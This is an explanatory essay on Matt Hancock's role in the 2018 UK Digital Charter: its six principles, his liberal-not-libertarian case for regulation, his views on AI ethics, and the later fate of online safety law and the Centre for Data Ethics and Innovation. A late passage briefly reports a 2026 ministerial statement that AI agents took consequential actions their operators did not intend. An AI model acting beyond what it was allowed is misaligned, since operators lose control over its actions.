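# Matt Hancock and the UK Digital Charter: his case for tech ethics and regulation

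## What was the Digital Charter, and what did it say?

The Digital Charter was a non-binding UK government policy paper about the internet and the technologies that depend on it. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) published it on 25 January 2018. The paper was about two pages long and listed six principles for the online world and seven areas where ministers planned to act, including online safety, the legal position of social media companies and the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI).

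Matt Hancock, a Conservative MP, was the minister who launched the charter. The UK Government's official biography, *The Rt Hon Matt Hancock*, says he became Minister of State for Digital in July 2016, with a brief including broadband, broadcasting, cyber security and the tech industry. He became Secretary of State, the head of the department, on 8 January 2018. The charter came out 17 days later, and he moved to the health ministry on 9 July. Exeter College, Oxford's *Matt Hancock appointed Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport* (2018) names Karen Bradley as his predecessor. The government had first promised a charter under Bradley, and Hancock had already spent months answering questions about it as digital minister.

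### From manifesto to Davos

The Conservatives announced the Digital Charter in their manifesto for the June 2017 general election. They wanted Britain to be the best place in the world to start a digital business and the safest place to be online. They also promised to back the charter with a regulatory framework in law. Regulators would be able to fine or prosecute companies that failed in their legal duties, and ministers would be able to charge social media companies a levy to fund work against internet harms.

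The party lost its majority at that election. On 21 June the charter reappeared in the Queen's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for the coming session of Parliament. The accompanying briefing from the Prime Minister's Office, *The Queen's Speech 2017* (2017), kept both aims and a promise of "an effective regulatory framework", but its pages on the charter include no fines or levy. It also listed the charter under "non-legislative measures", separate from the session's 27 Bills and draft Bills. Jim Killock, who ran the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, noted this the same day in *Queen's speech 2017* (Killock, 2017). He described the charter as "some kind of policy intervention" and could only guess whether the talk of regulation still meant fines for social media companies.

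For seven months after that, the charter had no text. In a written answer to an MP on 5 July, Hancock (2017), in *Digital Technology*, described it as a coming framework for how businesses, individuals and wider society should act online. In a second answer on 30 November, also titled *Digital Technology*, Hancock (2017) was asked when the proposals would appear and replied that the government was "already making important progress through our Digital Charter". His examples were an October consultation paper on internet safety and money in the Budget for a new centre on data ethics. Ministers had begun these projects before they had written the charter, so it is hard to credit the charter with causing them.

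The text finally came out on the day that Prime Minister Theresa May addressed the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. In *PM's speech at Davos 2018*, May (2018) went through all six principles. She cited a new survey in which seven in ten people in the UK thought social media companies did too little to stop illegal or unethical behaviour on their platforms. She called the charter "profoundly pro-business", arguing that digital companies need the public's trust and were losing it. Earlier that day, in *Matt Hancock's speech in Davos on Reimagining Policy-Making for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Hancock had introduced the charter to a smaller session as a move "from libertarian to liberal values", an argument the next section discusses.

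### The text of January 2018

The government's web page for the charter now shows only a rewritten version from April 2019. Open Rights Group's *Digital Charter* reproduces the January 2018 wording of the principles and priorities. They match the account in *UK Government publishes digital charter to codify 'same rights and behaviour online as offline'* (Trendall, 2018), which appeared in the Scottish magazine Holyrood four days after the charter was published.

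The Charter kept the manifesto's two aims almost unchanged. One, as quoted in Open Rights Group's *ORG policy update 26 January 2018* (2018), was to make the UK "the safest place to be online"; the other was to make it the best country in which to start and grow a digital company. Ministers did not think these aims conflicted. They called the combination "innovation-friendly regulation", meaning rules that protect the public without holding back new products. The model they cited repeatedly was the "regulatory sandbox" run by the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms. It let a start-up try out a product on real customers without meeting all the usual compliance requirements, while the regulator kept safeguards in place.

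The Charter then said that people could use the internet to spread terrorist material, to bully and abuse, and to undermine civil discourse, objective news and intellectual property. The government's response to these problems was "a rolling programme of work to agree norms and rules for the online world". This work would include changing what people expect of each other, agreeing new standards and possibly changing the law. May's speech helps explain "norms", the vaguest part of the programme. She gave online hatred and bullying as cases where society needs expectations of civilised behaviour that legislation cannot produce.

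The six principles, slightly paraphrased, were these:

1. The internet should be free, open and accessible.
2. People should understand which rules apply to them online.
3. Personal data should be "respected and used appropriately".
4. There should be protections to keep people safe online, children above all.
5. People's offline rights must have the same protection online.
6. Society should share the social and economic benefits of new technology fairly.

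Hardly anyone would oppose these principles, partly because none of them names a person or company that has to do something. That also makes them hard to apply. The charter doesn't specify who must respect personal data or who decides what counts as appropriate use. It also has no rule for cases where two principles conflict, as the first and fourth will whenever a safety measure makes part of the internet less open.

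The fifth principle, which mattered most to ministers, was online-offline parity, the idea that people should have the same rights and be held to the same standards online as offline. The government called this its "starting point". Hancock had been using the idea since 2017, when he argued in a speech, the UK Government's *The future of the internet*, that the "delicate and careful limits" which generations had worked out for life offline should also apply online. He could point to prosecutors who already treated online abuse as seriously as any other kind. Parity is easy to apply to threats, which can be treated the same way whether they are sent by post or online. It gives less guidance on things with no offline counterpart, such as a news feed that software tailors to each user.

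The Charter set out its work programme after the principles. This was a list of policy projects that the government said it would keep up to date. It began with the digital economy, where the goal was to help technology companies start and grow.

Next came online harms, the government's term for illegal or harmful content and behaviour on the internet, such as child abuse material, terrorist propaganda and bullying. In the January text, the government proposed to build people's "understanding and resilience" and to encourage industry to develop technical solutions. The text contained no plan to compel anyone, which fitted the policy of the time. In reply to a parliamentary question about May's Davos speech, the government said that in general it "favours a self-regulatory approach to the internet" (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*). Under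 self-regulation, companies write and enforce their own rules and face no legal penalty if they fail to. As an example of success, the government cited the family-friendly filters that internet providers had offered to most broadband customers without any law requiring it.

The main alternative, a duty of care, had barely been developed at that point. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to the people who use a place or service; an employer owes one to its staff, for instance. According to Carnegie UK's *Lords Communications and Digital Committee enquiry into Digital Regulation* (2021), the law professor Lorna Woods and the former civil servant William Perrin began working out in early 2018 how such a duty, enforced by a regulator, might reduce online harms. Ministers adopted a duty of care as policy only in 2019.

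The charter listed platform liability, the legal responsibility of a website or app for what its users post, as a separate item. Under the EU rules that then applied in Britain, a company that merely hosted other people's posts was generally not liable for illegal ones until it knew about them. May thought this position "increasingly unsustainable", since the big platforms were "no longer just passive hosts". But she conceded that the law for publishers, who are legally responsible for everything they print, would not transfer easily to platforms, and raised the possibility of a new legal category between host and publisher. Hancock's speech that day promised "sorting out platform liability", while the charter said more cautiously that the government would be "looking at" it, including whether it could get more out of existing laws.

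On data and AI ethics, the government undertook to ensure that organisations use data safely and ethically, and that decisions based on data are fair and "appropriately transparent". The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was meant to help. The BBC's *UK PM seeks 'safe and ethical' artificial intelligence* pointed out that this was an advisory body which ministers had already announced in the autumn Budget. It could study and recommend but had no power to regulate.

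The remaining entries were shorter. For digital markets, the government wanted people to have better control of their data, including "data portability", the ability to move it from one service to another. On disinformation, it aimed to limit the spread and effect of material meant to mislead for political, personal or financial gain. It also wanted to take some of the burden of cyber security off ordinary users, so that devices would arrive already secure.

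The text closed with promises about how the government would make policy, but they did not specify what the policy would be or when it would come. The government would not develop the charter alone, and it asked the tech sector, other businesses and civil society to "own these challenges with us". Most of the specific commitments appear nearly unchanged in the later version, the UK Government's *Digital Charter* (2019). Ministers would make it easy for citizens to give their views, and would set an example in what the state buys and how it handles its own data. They would go to technology companies for answers to technical problems instead of dictating solutions, and would consider every kind of remedy, including new laws.

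### What kind of document it was

Despite its name, the Digital Charter created no rights or duties, set up no regulator and imposed no penalties. The government classified it as a "policy paper", a category that the UK Government's publishing guidance defines as publications that "explain the government's position on something". The category also includes strategies, action plans and White Papers. White Papers set out proposals for future law and normally lead to a Bill, but they have no more legal force than the charter did. To impose a duty on a company, ministers would have needed an Act of Parliament or regulations under one.

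On the question of legislation the government's language had also weakened. In the manifesto the Conservatives said they *would* establish a framework in law. The UK Government's *Digital Charter* (2018), the publication page, still carries the January formula, in which the government "may need to update" laws and regulations. (By April 2019 "may" had turned into "will".)

A list of principles can still be useful. UK Parliament's *Regulating in a digital world*, a report by the House of Lords Communications Committee, cites the charter in a passage on how principles can inform regulation. Where a problem affects several industries, each with its own regulator, shared principles give regulators and lawmakers a common framework. The six principles seem best described as guidance for the people who write rules, and any benefit to the public would have to come from rules that did not yet exist.

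The government also called the charter "a living document" which it would update as the work advanced. Hancock presented this as following his own advice about agile government, since the charter would sit online and change as technology changed. That has some merit in a field where a statute can be out of date within a few years. It also meant that ministers could rewrite the text whenever they liked, without a vote, and that the new version would replace the old one on the page. They did so once. The page's history has two entries, for January 2018 and April 2019, and the second describes the charter as an "updated draft".

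### One principle against one law

The principle on personal data is a good test of the charter, because Parliament was passing a law on the same subject in the same months. Suppose a woman wants to know what a social network holds about her, and wants some of it deleted. She could tell the company or her MP that the government believes "personal data should be respected and used appropriately", or send DCMS her views. If the company ignored her, she would have no regulator to complain to and no case to bring under the charter, because it set no rules that the company could breach.

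Her position changed with the Data Protection Act 2018, which worked together with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that took effect on 25 May 2018. The *Data Protection Bill Briefing* (2017) from Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, lists eight rights under the GDPR, including the rights to see one's data, correct it, have it erased, move it elsewhere and challenge decisions made by a machine. Our user could therefore send the network a request, which it would normally have a month to answer. If it refused without good reason, she could complain to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, or go to court. She would not always win, because a company may keep data if it has legitimate grounds, and other exemptions apply. But the company has to give a reason that a regulator or a judge can examine.

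The International Business Times reported in June 2017 that the regulator could already fine firms up to £500,000 after a major data breach under the older law, and that the government planned to give it stronger powers.

None of this would be due to the charter. UK Parliament records show that the Data Protection Bill entered the House of Lords on 13 September 2017 and reached the Commons on 18 January 2018, a week before the charter came out. It became law on 23 May. In the charter, the government cited the Bill as progress it had already made.

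Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, raised this difference with Hancock when the Commons debated the Bill on 5 March 2018. According to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Debate*, she objected that the charter "suggests only that private companies follow best practice" and asked why there was no Bill of data rights. Hancock agreed that data rights mattered and pointed her to the Bill under debate for the right to the protection of personal data.

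## How did Hancock justify setting rules for the internet and AI?

Hancock argued that rules would make people freer online and help the technology industry grow. He developed this argument in speeches over two years, first as Minister for the Cabinet Office and then in two posts at DCMS. He had made most of it before the Digital Charter was written.

### From data science to Davos

Hancock's starting point in *Data Science Ethical Framework launch* was that the biggest risk would be to do nothing. He told this to civil servants who analyse large sets of data when he launched guidance for them on 19 May 2016. He wanted the guidance to protect privacy and reassure the public, but also to give officials the confidence to try new techniques. One of his examples was scanning social media posts about sickness to predict where norovirus, a stomach bug, would break out next.

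He was right that delay has drawbacks, which people often forget when they weigh up a new technology. But he used the word "biggest" without comparing those drawbacks with anything else. In the norovirus case, the public gets an earlier warning of a stomach bug but the state reads what people post about their health, so a sensible official might decide to do nothing.

In the same speech Hancock dismissed the fear of mass unemployment. The Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in the early 19th century, the economist John Maynard Keynes and the Labour leader Harold Wilson had all predicted the end of work, and Hancock said they had been wrong every time. He gave the standard economic argument that machines cut costs, people spend what they save on other things, and that spending creates new jobs.

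In December 2017, the sociologist Lord Giddens challenged Hancock on automation and jobs when Hancock gave evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (*Collated Oral Evidence Volume*). Giddens pointed out that farming had gone from 60% of the workforce to 1%, and manufacturing from 40% to 8 or 9%, which leaves services. If machines take over those jobs too, it isn't clear where people go next. Hancock replied that the government's task was the same whether or not this time was different: develop new jobs and train people for them. But if the new jobs don't appear, a government needs some other way to get people an income, so Giddens's question does affect policy.

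By November 2016 Hancock was digital minister, and his slogan was that the internet should be "liberal, not libertarian". He used it that month at the UK Internet Governance Forum, a national version of a UN meeting on how to run the internet, according to the UK Government transcript. As Hancock used the words, a libertarian thinks the internet does best without rules, while a liberal wants as much freedom as possible but accepts rules that stop people from harming each other. He quoted Edmund Burke, the 18th-century politician and writer, who thought liberty was social and depended on everyone accepting equal restraint.

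Hancock also gave two practical reasons. The first was that innovation was moving much faster than society could agree norms for it. The second was that market valuations of a technology were often wrong because they left out its "massive externalities", meaning the costs and benefits that fall on people outside the transaction. This second reason is probably his best economic argument, since it explains how a company can act sensibly in its own interest and still do damage.

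In *Matt Hancock's speech on technology at the Margaret Thatcher Conference on Security*, given in June 2017, Hancock said the internet had grown up on a "libertarian dream" in which a lack of rules would bring out the best in everyone. When he returned to the Internet Governance Forum that September, he compared the internet to a teenager that had taken risks and resented constraints, and said that it and the big companies on it now had to grow up. The comparison makes regulation sound like a natural stage of life, but companies don't become responsible with age. A mature company with the same incentives will probably behave the same way.

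Hancock also made his most serious philosophical argument in the September speech, according to the UK Government transcript. He quoted the 17th-century philosopher John Locke, who held that there is no freedom without law, because liberty means being free from restraint and violence by others. For example, if strangers threaten a woman online until she stops posting, she is less free even though no government has censored her. Hancock cited Evan Williams, a co-founder of Twitter, who had said that morning that one person's speech can make another less willing to speak.

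This is a good answer to anyone who thinks every rule reduces freedom, but it proves less than Hancock needed. Locke meant settled, published law, made by a legislature and applied by judges. The charter was not law, so on Locke's argument it would protect nobody until Parliament acted.

Hancock also appealed to national interest, saying that no country had yet worked out how to balance freedom and responsibility online and that whichever did would gain a "massive advantage". He hoped the whole free world would copy the British approach. A year earlier, he had told the same forum that slow-moving national legislation would never be the perfect tool for a global network. Both claims can be true, but the advantage then depends heavily on what other countries do.

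In *Matt Hancock's speech in Davos on Reimagining Policy-Making*, given in January 2018, Hancock advised other governments to adopt new technology themselves, make smarter regulations and get ethics right. He said that governments that did so would thrive, and that this was also the way to respond to populist concerns. He could point to the billions Britain had saved by putting public services online, and to the financial regulator's sandbox as an example of smarter regulation, which the aviation regulator was copying for drones. He gave no example of a society that had done well because of its ethical framework.

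### Four premises and where they conflict

Hancock argues from four premises in these speeches. The first is that freedom does not include the freedom to harm others. The second is that new rules should start from the principle that the same standards apply online and offline. The third is that good ethics makes people trust technology, and this trust lets markets grow. The fourth is that regulation must support innovation. These premises conflict little in an easy case such as images of child abuse.

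In *‘Internet safety’ just means internet censorship*, published in the online magazine Spiked, Myers (2018) objected that the "safest" internet in the world is China's, where the state restricts and censors access. Hancock had already answered this kind of objection in 2016, when he said that Britain bans incitement to racial hatred and nobody can credibly call it a repressive state for that.

His reply works for speech that is already illegal. But in June 2018, in *Matt Hancock speaking at the NSPCC "How safe are our children?" conference*, Hancock promised that ministers would propose laws against "both legal and illegal harms", and gave cyberbullying as an example. If a platform has to restrict something that people may lawfully say in a pub, the standards differ online and offline. Hancock could still defend such a rule as a way to prevent harm, but he could no longer say that he was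 only applying existing limits to the internet.

One of Hancock's own examples shows another difficulty with online-offline parity. In *Matt Hancock on 'The Future of the Media'*, he asked a media conference in March 2018 to imagine three parties posting a video online. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would handle it if a broadcaster put it on its on-demand service, and IPSO, a press complaints body, would handle it if a newspaper posted it, but no media regulator would be involved if an individual did. He meant to show a gap in the rules. But broadcasters, newspapers and private citizens have always had different rules offline too, so parity doesn't determine which set a YouTube video should follow.

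Hancock's argument about trust was the most likely to appeal to business. In *Matt Hancock speaking at the launch of the AI Sector Deal*, in April 2018, he said that trust underpins a strong economy and that trust in data underpins a strong digital economy. He therefore wanted ethics and innovation to be "mutually reinforcing, not mutually exclusive".

Hancock's own figures give little support to this argument. In *The Foothills of the Digital Age*, Hancock (2017) said that more than 80% of people did not feel in complete control of their data online. Despite this unease, he celebrated in the same speech a record £5.6 billion of investment in British technology in the first half of the year. ITPro's *AI will power Britain’s post-Brexit boom, says Matt Hancock* reported that in 2018 he attributed Britain's strength in AI partly to its data protection and ethics. He also credited cyber security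 and the links between universities, business and government, and it's hard to know how much any of these contributed.

A deeper problem is that trust depends on what people know. A company that secretly misuses data can keep its customers' trust for years, and a regulator who exposes the misuse will reduce trust, at least for a while, even though exposing it is right. Hancock's case for ethics is stronger when he bases it on harm, because that argument applies even if nobody notices the misuse.

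Hancock's reasons for regulating can conflict, as they do over age checks on pornography sites. He cited these checks as regulation that was sometimes necessary, and they fit both the harm premise and parity, since shops check ages too. But they cost the sites money, and an adult who has to prove his identity to a pornography site may well trust it less. The checks therefore look weak as a way to build trust and help markets, though they can still be justified as protection for children, with any harm to the market kept to a minimum. In these speeches Hancock did not say which aim should take priority.

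Rules also burden small companies more than large ones. In June 2018 Hancock acknowledged that start-ups had told the government they lacked the capacity and expertise to build safety into their products from the start. He offered them practical guidance, which would help a little. A large platform can hire more staff, so a rule aimed at the biggest companies may protect them from smaller rivals.

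### The platform as a public space

Hancock also put forward his most useful idea in the June speech, which he gave to a conference of the child protection charity NSPCC. He said that social media platforms are effectively public spaces, and that the owner of any public space "has a duty of care to the public who are invited in". No Act of Parliament imposed such a duty on platforms at the time, so he was using a legal term to make a moral claim.

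English law requires whoever controls a shopping centre to take reasonable care that visitors are reasonably safe, and to expect children to be less careful than adults. If a customer falls on a dark staircase, the owner can't defend himself by saying that he didn't push her, because he should have fixed the light. But he doesn't have to prevent every accident, and he isn't the author of what one customer shouts at another.

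A duty of care would suit the category between host and publisher that May had raised in Davos. In March Hancock had rejected full publisher liability, because a company legally responsible for every word could hardly let anyone post. A duty of care avoids that problem because it applies to how the owner runs the place. It also fits what Hancock asked of platforms in June: terms of use that children can understand, clear ways to report abuse, and an explanation of what the company did about each report. Four in ten people who answered the government's consultation had experienced online abuse, and four in ten thought social media companies did not take their concerns seriously enough. The analogy also justifies the duty on grounds other than growth, because the company invited its users in.

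The comparison with a shopping centre is harder to apply at the scale of the internet. Hancock praised YouTube because its automated flagging had led to the removal of 6.6 million videos in three months, or more than 70,000 a day. If 1% of those removals were mistakes, YouTube would be wrongly removing over 700 videos a day. Shopping centres don't eject visitors at that rate or rely on software to identify them. A duty to take reasonable steps can still apply, but someone has to decide how many videos can reasonably be removed by mistake and how many can reasonably be left up by mistake.

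The comparison with a public space is even weaker for private messages, which aren't public in any ordinary sense. Hancock cited 3,000 online grooming offences over the previous year, and a groomer will usually want to talk to a child where nobody else can see. A duty that excluded private messages would therefore miss some of the worst harm to children. But if the duty covers them, the company may have to read or scan what people reasonably think is confidential, and the comparison can't justify that.

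The analogy sets too low a standard for companies that use algorithmic recommendation. A platform's recommendation software does something close to studying each visitor and leading her to whatever will keep her there longest, which the owner of a shopping centre doesn't do. When the software repeatedly shows a teenager videos about self-harm made by other users, it is the company's system that chose them for her. That is the company's own conduct, and it seems to call for a stricter standard than failing to fix a light. Hancock came closer to this in March, when he spoke of a duty to "curate" an online world of trust. In *Anne McElvoy profiles Matt Hancock*, McElvoy wondered in 2018 how far he would press technology companies for insight into their algorithms. A regulator would need it to enforce any duty over recommendations.

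### His views on AI

In *Matt Hancock speaking at the Change Makers Summit* (24 April 2018), Hancock raised three ethical questions about AI: whether it is right for companies to predict people's sexuality and ethnicity and tailor their services to match, whether an algorithm should dictate whom to save in a car crash, and what to do if code starts to reproduce society's unconscious biases. He called these real policy questions that Parliament and the courts would soon face. He didn't answer them, and looked to the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation for advice.

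Hancock drew his best argument for public rules on AI from the car-crash question, and he had made that argument to the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence four months earlier. A human driver reacts in an instant, without anyone having to say beforehand whose life comes first, but the algorithm in a driverless car makes that choice explicit. Developers did not want to make the choice themselves, and Hancock thought it reasonable for them to call it a social decision rather than a commercial one. The technology site Verdict reported that he told an industry conference the same month that such companies wanted a framework to work within.

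In the car crash example, the industry was asking for rules. A company that profits from guessing its customers' ethnicity has no such reason to ask, and the customers may never find out. Biased code is also hard to spot, because a woman refused a loan by an algorithm sees only her own result. Ethnic profiling and biased code are better cases for compulsory rules than the car crash, because neither the company nor the customer is likely to raise the problem.

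Hancock nevertheless closed the April speech by declaring himself "on the side of the disruptors". He said that people who try to hold back change always lose, citing the Luddites, the cart drivers who protested against the railways and the opponents of commercial television. We can't fight new technology, he argued, but we can shape it. His examples were all technologies that spread despite opposition. They did not include human reproductive cloning, which Britain banned in 2001 and which remains banned.

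The cloning ban matters because Hancock took his model for governing AI from fertility medicine. He told the Lords committee that he wanted ethicists to work alongside technical experts, as they did at the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. But clinics can't offer IVF without a licence from that authority. Hancock conceded that his advisory centre was in this respect more like the National Infrastructure Commission, which recommends changes to policy. He also wanted other regulators to copy the sandbox rather than refuse a new product until the company had proved that it worked, as a licensing authority does. Hancock wanted the kind of public confidence that the fertility regulator had earned, but without the licensing power that had helped it earn that confidence.

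He saw no need for a separate AI regulator either. Viscount Ridley, a Conservative peer, suggested to him that AI was more like electricity, which every industry uses, than like the fertility industry. Hancock agreed, and said every regulator would have to understand AI's effects in its own field. He thought the Information Commissioner already regulated the core of AI, "because it regulates data usage and ultimately AI is a big-data technology". Asked about autonomous weapons, he said existing humanitarian law was sufficient, although countries had not agreed on a definition of such weapons.

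His later statements as Health Secretary were mostly about getting AI into use. In September 2019, according to Digital Health's *AI Lab will ‘train’ algorithms and develop frameworks, Hancock says* (2019), he said a new national laboratory would make sure the right laws and ethical frameworks were in place. In January 2020, in *Better tech*, he announced £140 million to speed up the testing and adoption of AI tools in the NHS. He complained that new products took an average of 17 years to go from successful trial to mainstream use, and he told health regulators to update their rules. A year later, Digital Health's *UK will work with G7 and others to look at AI standards* (2021) reported his promise to work with other countries on recognised standards for AI, including their "ethical underpinnings".

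The dangers Hancock named on these occasions were mainly privacy, bias, lost jobs and harmful content. Each involves a person or company misusing a system or building it carelessly. He said little about systems that act against the wishes of the people running them. He came closest at the 2017 industry conference, where he said that people worried about AI "if it gets out of hand". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Integral to Our Economy & Society, says DCMS Secretary of State* quotes him as saying that AI was revolutionary because it improves as it learns, but he presented this as an opportunity.

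He also said little about attackers using AI, although the Lords committee had heard about it two weeks before he appeared. Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research, told the committee that he expected states to develop AI cyberweapons first and a wider range of people to have them within ten years. The committee's earliest witnesses had included Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligent machines. So these concerns were not obscure, though few ministers anywhere were giving speeches about them.

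The risks of AI systems acting outside human control are now a large part of British policy. In September 2026, Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that AI agents had taken consequential actions that summer which their operators did not intend (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). In November, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The data protection law that Hancock relied on is of little use against an agent that does something dangerous without using anyone's personal data.

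## What did the charter's work programme produce?

The work on online harms went furthest of the charter's seven priorities and led to an Act of Parliament in 2023. The government set up the ethics centre it had promised, but never made it legally independent and eventually broke it up. It dropped platform liability as a separate project after little more than a year.

### Online safety

DCMS had started work on online safety before the charter was written. In October 2017 it published a Green Paper on internet safety, a consultation document that comes before firm proposals. The UK government called this "just the first part of work to develop a Digital Charter". Ministers asked for views on a code of practice for social media companies, regular reports from the companies on how they dealt with complaints, and a levy. The Digital Economy Act 2017 already required the government to issue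 such a code, as the law firm RPC pointed out in *Online platforms* (2017), but companies did not have to follow it.

Voluntary codes had a poor record. In a Commons committee report, the NSPCC counted 13 earlier codes and said that they and other forms of self-regulation had not meaningfully reduced harm to children online, because nobody could force companies to do more. The charity was campaigning for a law, so its criticism was to be expected, but by then the minister in charge had said much the same.

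Hancock did so in a television interview on 20 May 2018. According to the BBC's *New internet laws pledged as social media firms snub talks*, he said he had invited the 14 biggest social media companies to talks and four had come. He agreed that he lacked the power to police them, admitted self-policing had not worked, and said the absences had given him "a big impetus" to legislate. He complained that Facebook, Google and Twitter got all the attention while newer platforms escaped it. His example was musical.ly, which had over a million users and had not attended the talks. The video app later merged into TikTok.

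The poor attendance showed how little a minister could do under self-regulation, since he couldn't get most of the companies to attend a meeting. Attendance is weak evidence about safety, though, because a company could come to every meeting without protecting anyone.

The same day, in the UK government's *New laws to make social media safer*, Hancock promised a White Paper by the end of the year and then legislation on "both legal and illegal harms". The government presented this as part of the Digital Charter. It kept the voluntary approach for the time being. In the *Government response to the Internet Safety Strategy Green Paper* (2018), ministers said they would encourage platforms with more than 250,000 British users to adopt the code, and would spend six months seeing how many did.

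The survey behind these plans was small. The nearly 600 people and organisations who answered had chosen to take part, so their answers can't tell us how common online abuse was in the country. DCMS also seems to have reversed one result. In the full response, only 41% of those who answered (66 people) thought that companies took their complaints seriously. In the press release, this became four in ten who said that companies did not, which makes the companies look better than the survey did. The consultation had already asked about a duty of care, and 95% of organisations but only 32% of individuals agreed that platforms had a duty to remove and reduce bad content or behaviour.

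The White Paper came out in April 2019, just over three months late and nine months after Hancock had left for the health ministry. His successor, Jeremy Wright, published it with the Home Secretary, Sajid Javid. The UK government's *Online Harms White Paper* (2019) proposed a statutory duty of care, overseen by an independent regulator, for companies that let users share content or interact. It described large platforms as "akin to public spaces", a comparison Hancock had drawn in June 2018.

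The regulator would write codes of practice explaining how to meet the duty. A company could depart from a code if it could show the regulator that its own method worked at least as well. The regulator could demand information, including about how algorithms choose what people see, and could fine companies that failed to meet the duty. Ministers also asked for views on harsher penalties: making senior managers personally liable, removing a company from search results and app stores, and blocking its site. The levy from the 2017 manifesto was one option for funding the regulator.

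Parliament did not pass the Online Safety Act until October 2023, under the fourth prime minister since the charter's launch. The Act made Ofcom the regulator and allowed it to fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It gave companies narrower duties, such as assessing and reducing the risk of illegal content on their services, rather than one general duty of care.

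In 2022 ministers removed from the bill the duties on content that is legal but harmful to adults, after critics objected that companies would delete lawful speech to be safe. Hancock's promise to deal with legal harms therefore survived mainly for children. The White Paper had also said that companies would not have to scan private channels for illegal content. Under the Act, however, Ofcom can require a company to use approved technology to look for child abuse material, including in private messages, though ministers said in 2023 that it would do so only where technically feasible.

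The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and those protecting children in July. The July duties included age checks on pornography. Ministers had meant to introduce these checks in April 2018 under the Digital Economy Act, but abandoned the plan in 2019. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000, and in December it fined AVS Group, which runs pornography sites, £1 million for inadequate age checks. In January 2026 Ofcom began investigating X, formerly Twitter, after people used X's AI chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people.

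These first fines were small, and neither company was among the giants that Hancock had complained about. 4chan has also gone to an American court to argue that Ofcom has no authority over it. Still, Ofcom fined 4chan for not answering its requests for information, whereas in 2018 ten companies could ignore a minister's invitation without penalty.

### Data and AI ethics

In June 2018 Hancock published a Data Ethics Framework for the public sector, a successor to the guidance he had launched in 2016. UKAuthority listed its seven principles:

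1. Be clear about the user need and the public benefit.
2. Know the relevant laws and codes of practice.
3. Use data in proportion to the need.
4. Understand the limits of the data.
5. Use robust methods and stay within your skills.
6. Make your work transparent and be accountable for it.
7. Embed responsible use of data.

The principles came with a workbook where teams could record their decisions. The most practical part was for officials who buy software. According to The Register's *The only way is ethics*, it told them to ask suppliers what data they had used to train an algorithm, how far people could interpret its results, and whether anyone else could test its performance. A buyer who doesn't ask these questions before signing may never get the answers. But the framework was guidance, and officials who skipped the questions faced no penalty under it.

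At the same time, Hancock opened a consultation on the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). The centre would look for gaps in the rules on data and AI, including those that new technology was about to create, and work out good practice with industry and regulators, for example in voluntary codes. It would also advise ministers when a problem needed a new policy or law.

The Centre would not regulate anyone, the UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* explained, because ministers believed that Britain already had strong regulators for the industries that use data and that any new powers should probably go to them. This makes sense for lending algorithms at banks, which already have a regulator who knows the business, but less sense for a government department that uses software to predict welfare fraud, because no industry regulator oversees the department.

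The Centre had no powers, so it had to rely on its reputation for independence, and ministers seemed to accept this. They promised to put it on a statutory footing, through an Act of Parliament, "as soon as possible". They called this "critical" to its independence and authority, and suggested that it might also need a legal power to demand information.

By November 2018 the promise to legislate was already weaker. In its consultation response, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, DCMS still intended to legislate, but at "the earliest appropriate opportunity" and subject to approvals and parliamentary time. The delay itself was reasonable, as most respondents wanted the Centre to work for a while before Parliament fixed its functions. More worryingly, the chair had to agree each year's work programme with the Secretary of State, which gave the minister a say in what his independent adviser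 could look into.

The government did not keep its promise to give the Centre a statutory footing. On 10 September 2021 the minister for data, John Whittingdale, announced that he was not planning one "at this time" (UK Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2021). The Centre would now concentrate on putting the government's own data and AI policy into practice, and would no longer have to report to Parliament separately from DCMS. Whittingdale thought its existing status adequate for this work, which makes sense because a body that carries out ministers' policy doesn't need protection from them. But the government had also given up on having an independent adviser, which was a bigger change than dropping the legislation.

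The Centre's advisory board closed on 9 September 2023. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported that ministers had disbanded the eight-member board without a public announcement, two months before Britain hosted a global summit on AI safety. Neil Lawrence, the interim chair, said that nobody had discussed it with him first. The government said in a parliamentary answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023), that the members' fixed terms had ended and that the Centre would consult a broader pool of experts.

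Both accounts can be true, since ministers could have renewed or replaced the members but chose not to. That decision matters because the members were appointed through the public appointments process and kept minutes of their meetings, whereas officials can pick whom they like from a pool. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who had co-led the government's 2017 review of AI, told a Lords committee that October that no independent board was now advising the government on AI strategy (Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023)).

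The Centre produced some useful work, including a standard form for public bodies to publish details of the algorithms they use to make decisions about people. A former board member told The Record that central government had not adopted it widely. Ministers had not pressed departments to use the form, and the Centre could not require it.

In February 2024 the government renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, dropping "ethics" from its name. The unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) explains that the government split it up in January 2025. The work on responsible use of AI in the public sector went to the Government Digital Service, the work on checking AI products to a new AI Opportunities Unit, and the research on public attitudes to a team on digital inclusion. All three were in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology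 (DSIT), which the government abolished in 2026. The Government Digital Service moved to the digital and culture ministry, so part of the Centre's work, now done by ordinary civil servants, has probably returned to the department where it began.

### Platform liability

In May 2018, ministers said they were still working on ways to increase platforms' liability. They said small changes were possible under EU law and larger ones would be possible once Britain had left. That autumn, an MP asked when they would finish, and the digital minister, Margot James, said the plans would appear in the White Paper (Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2018)).

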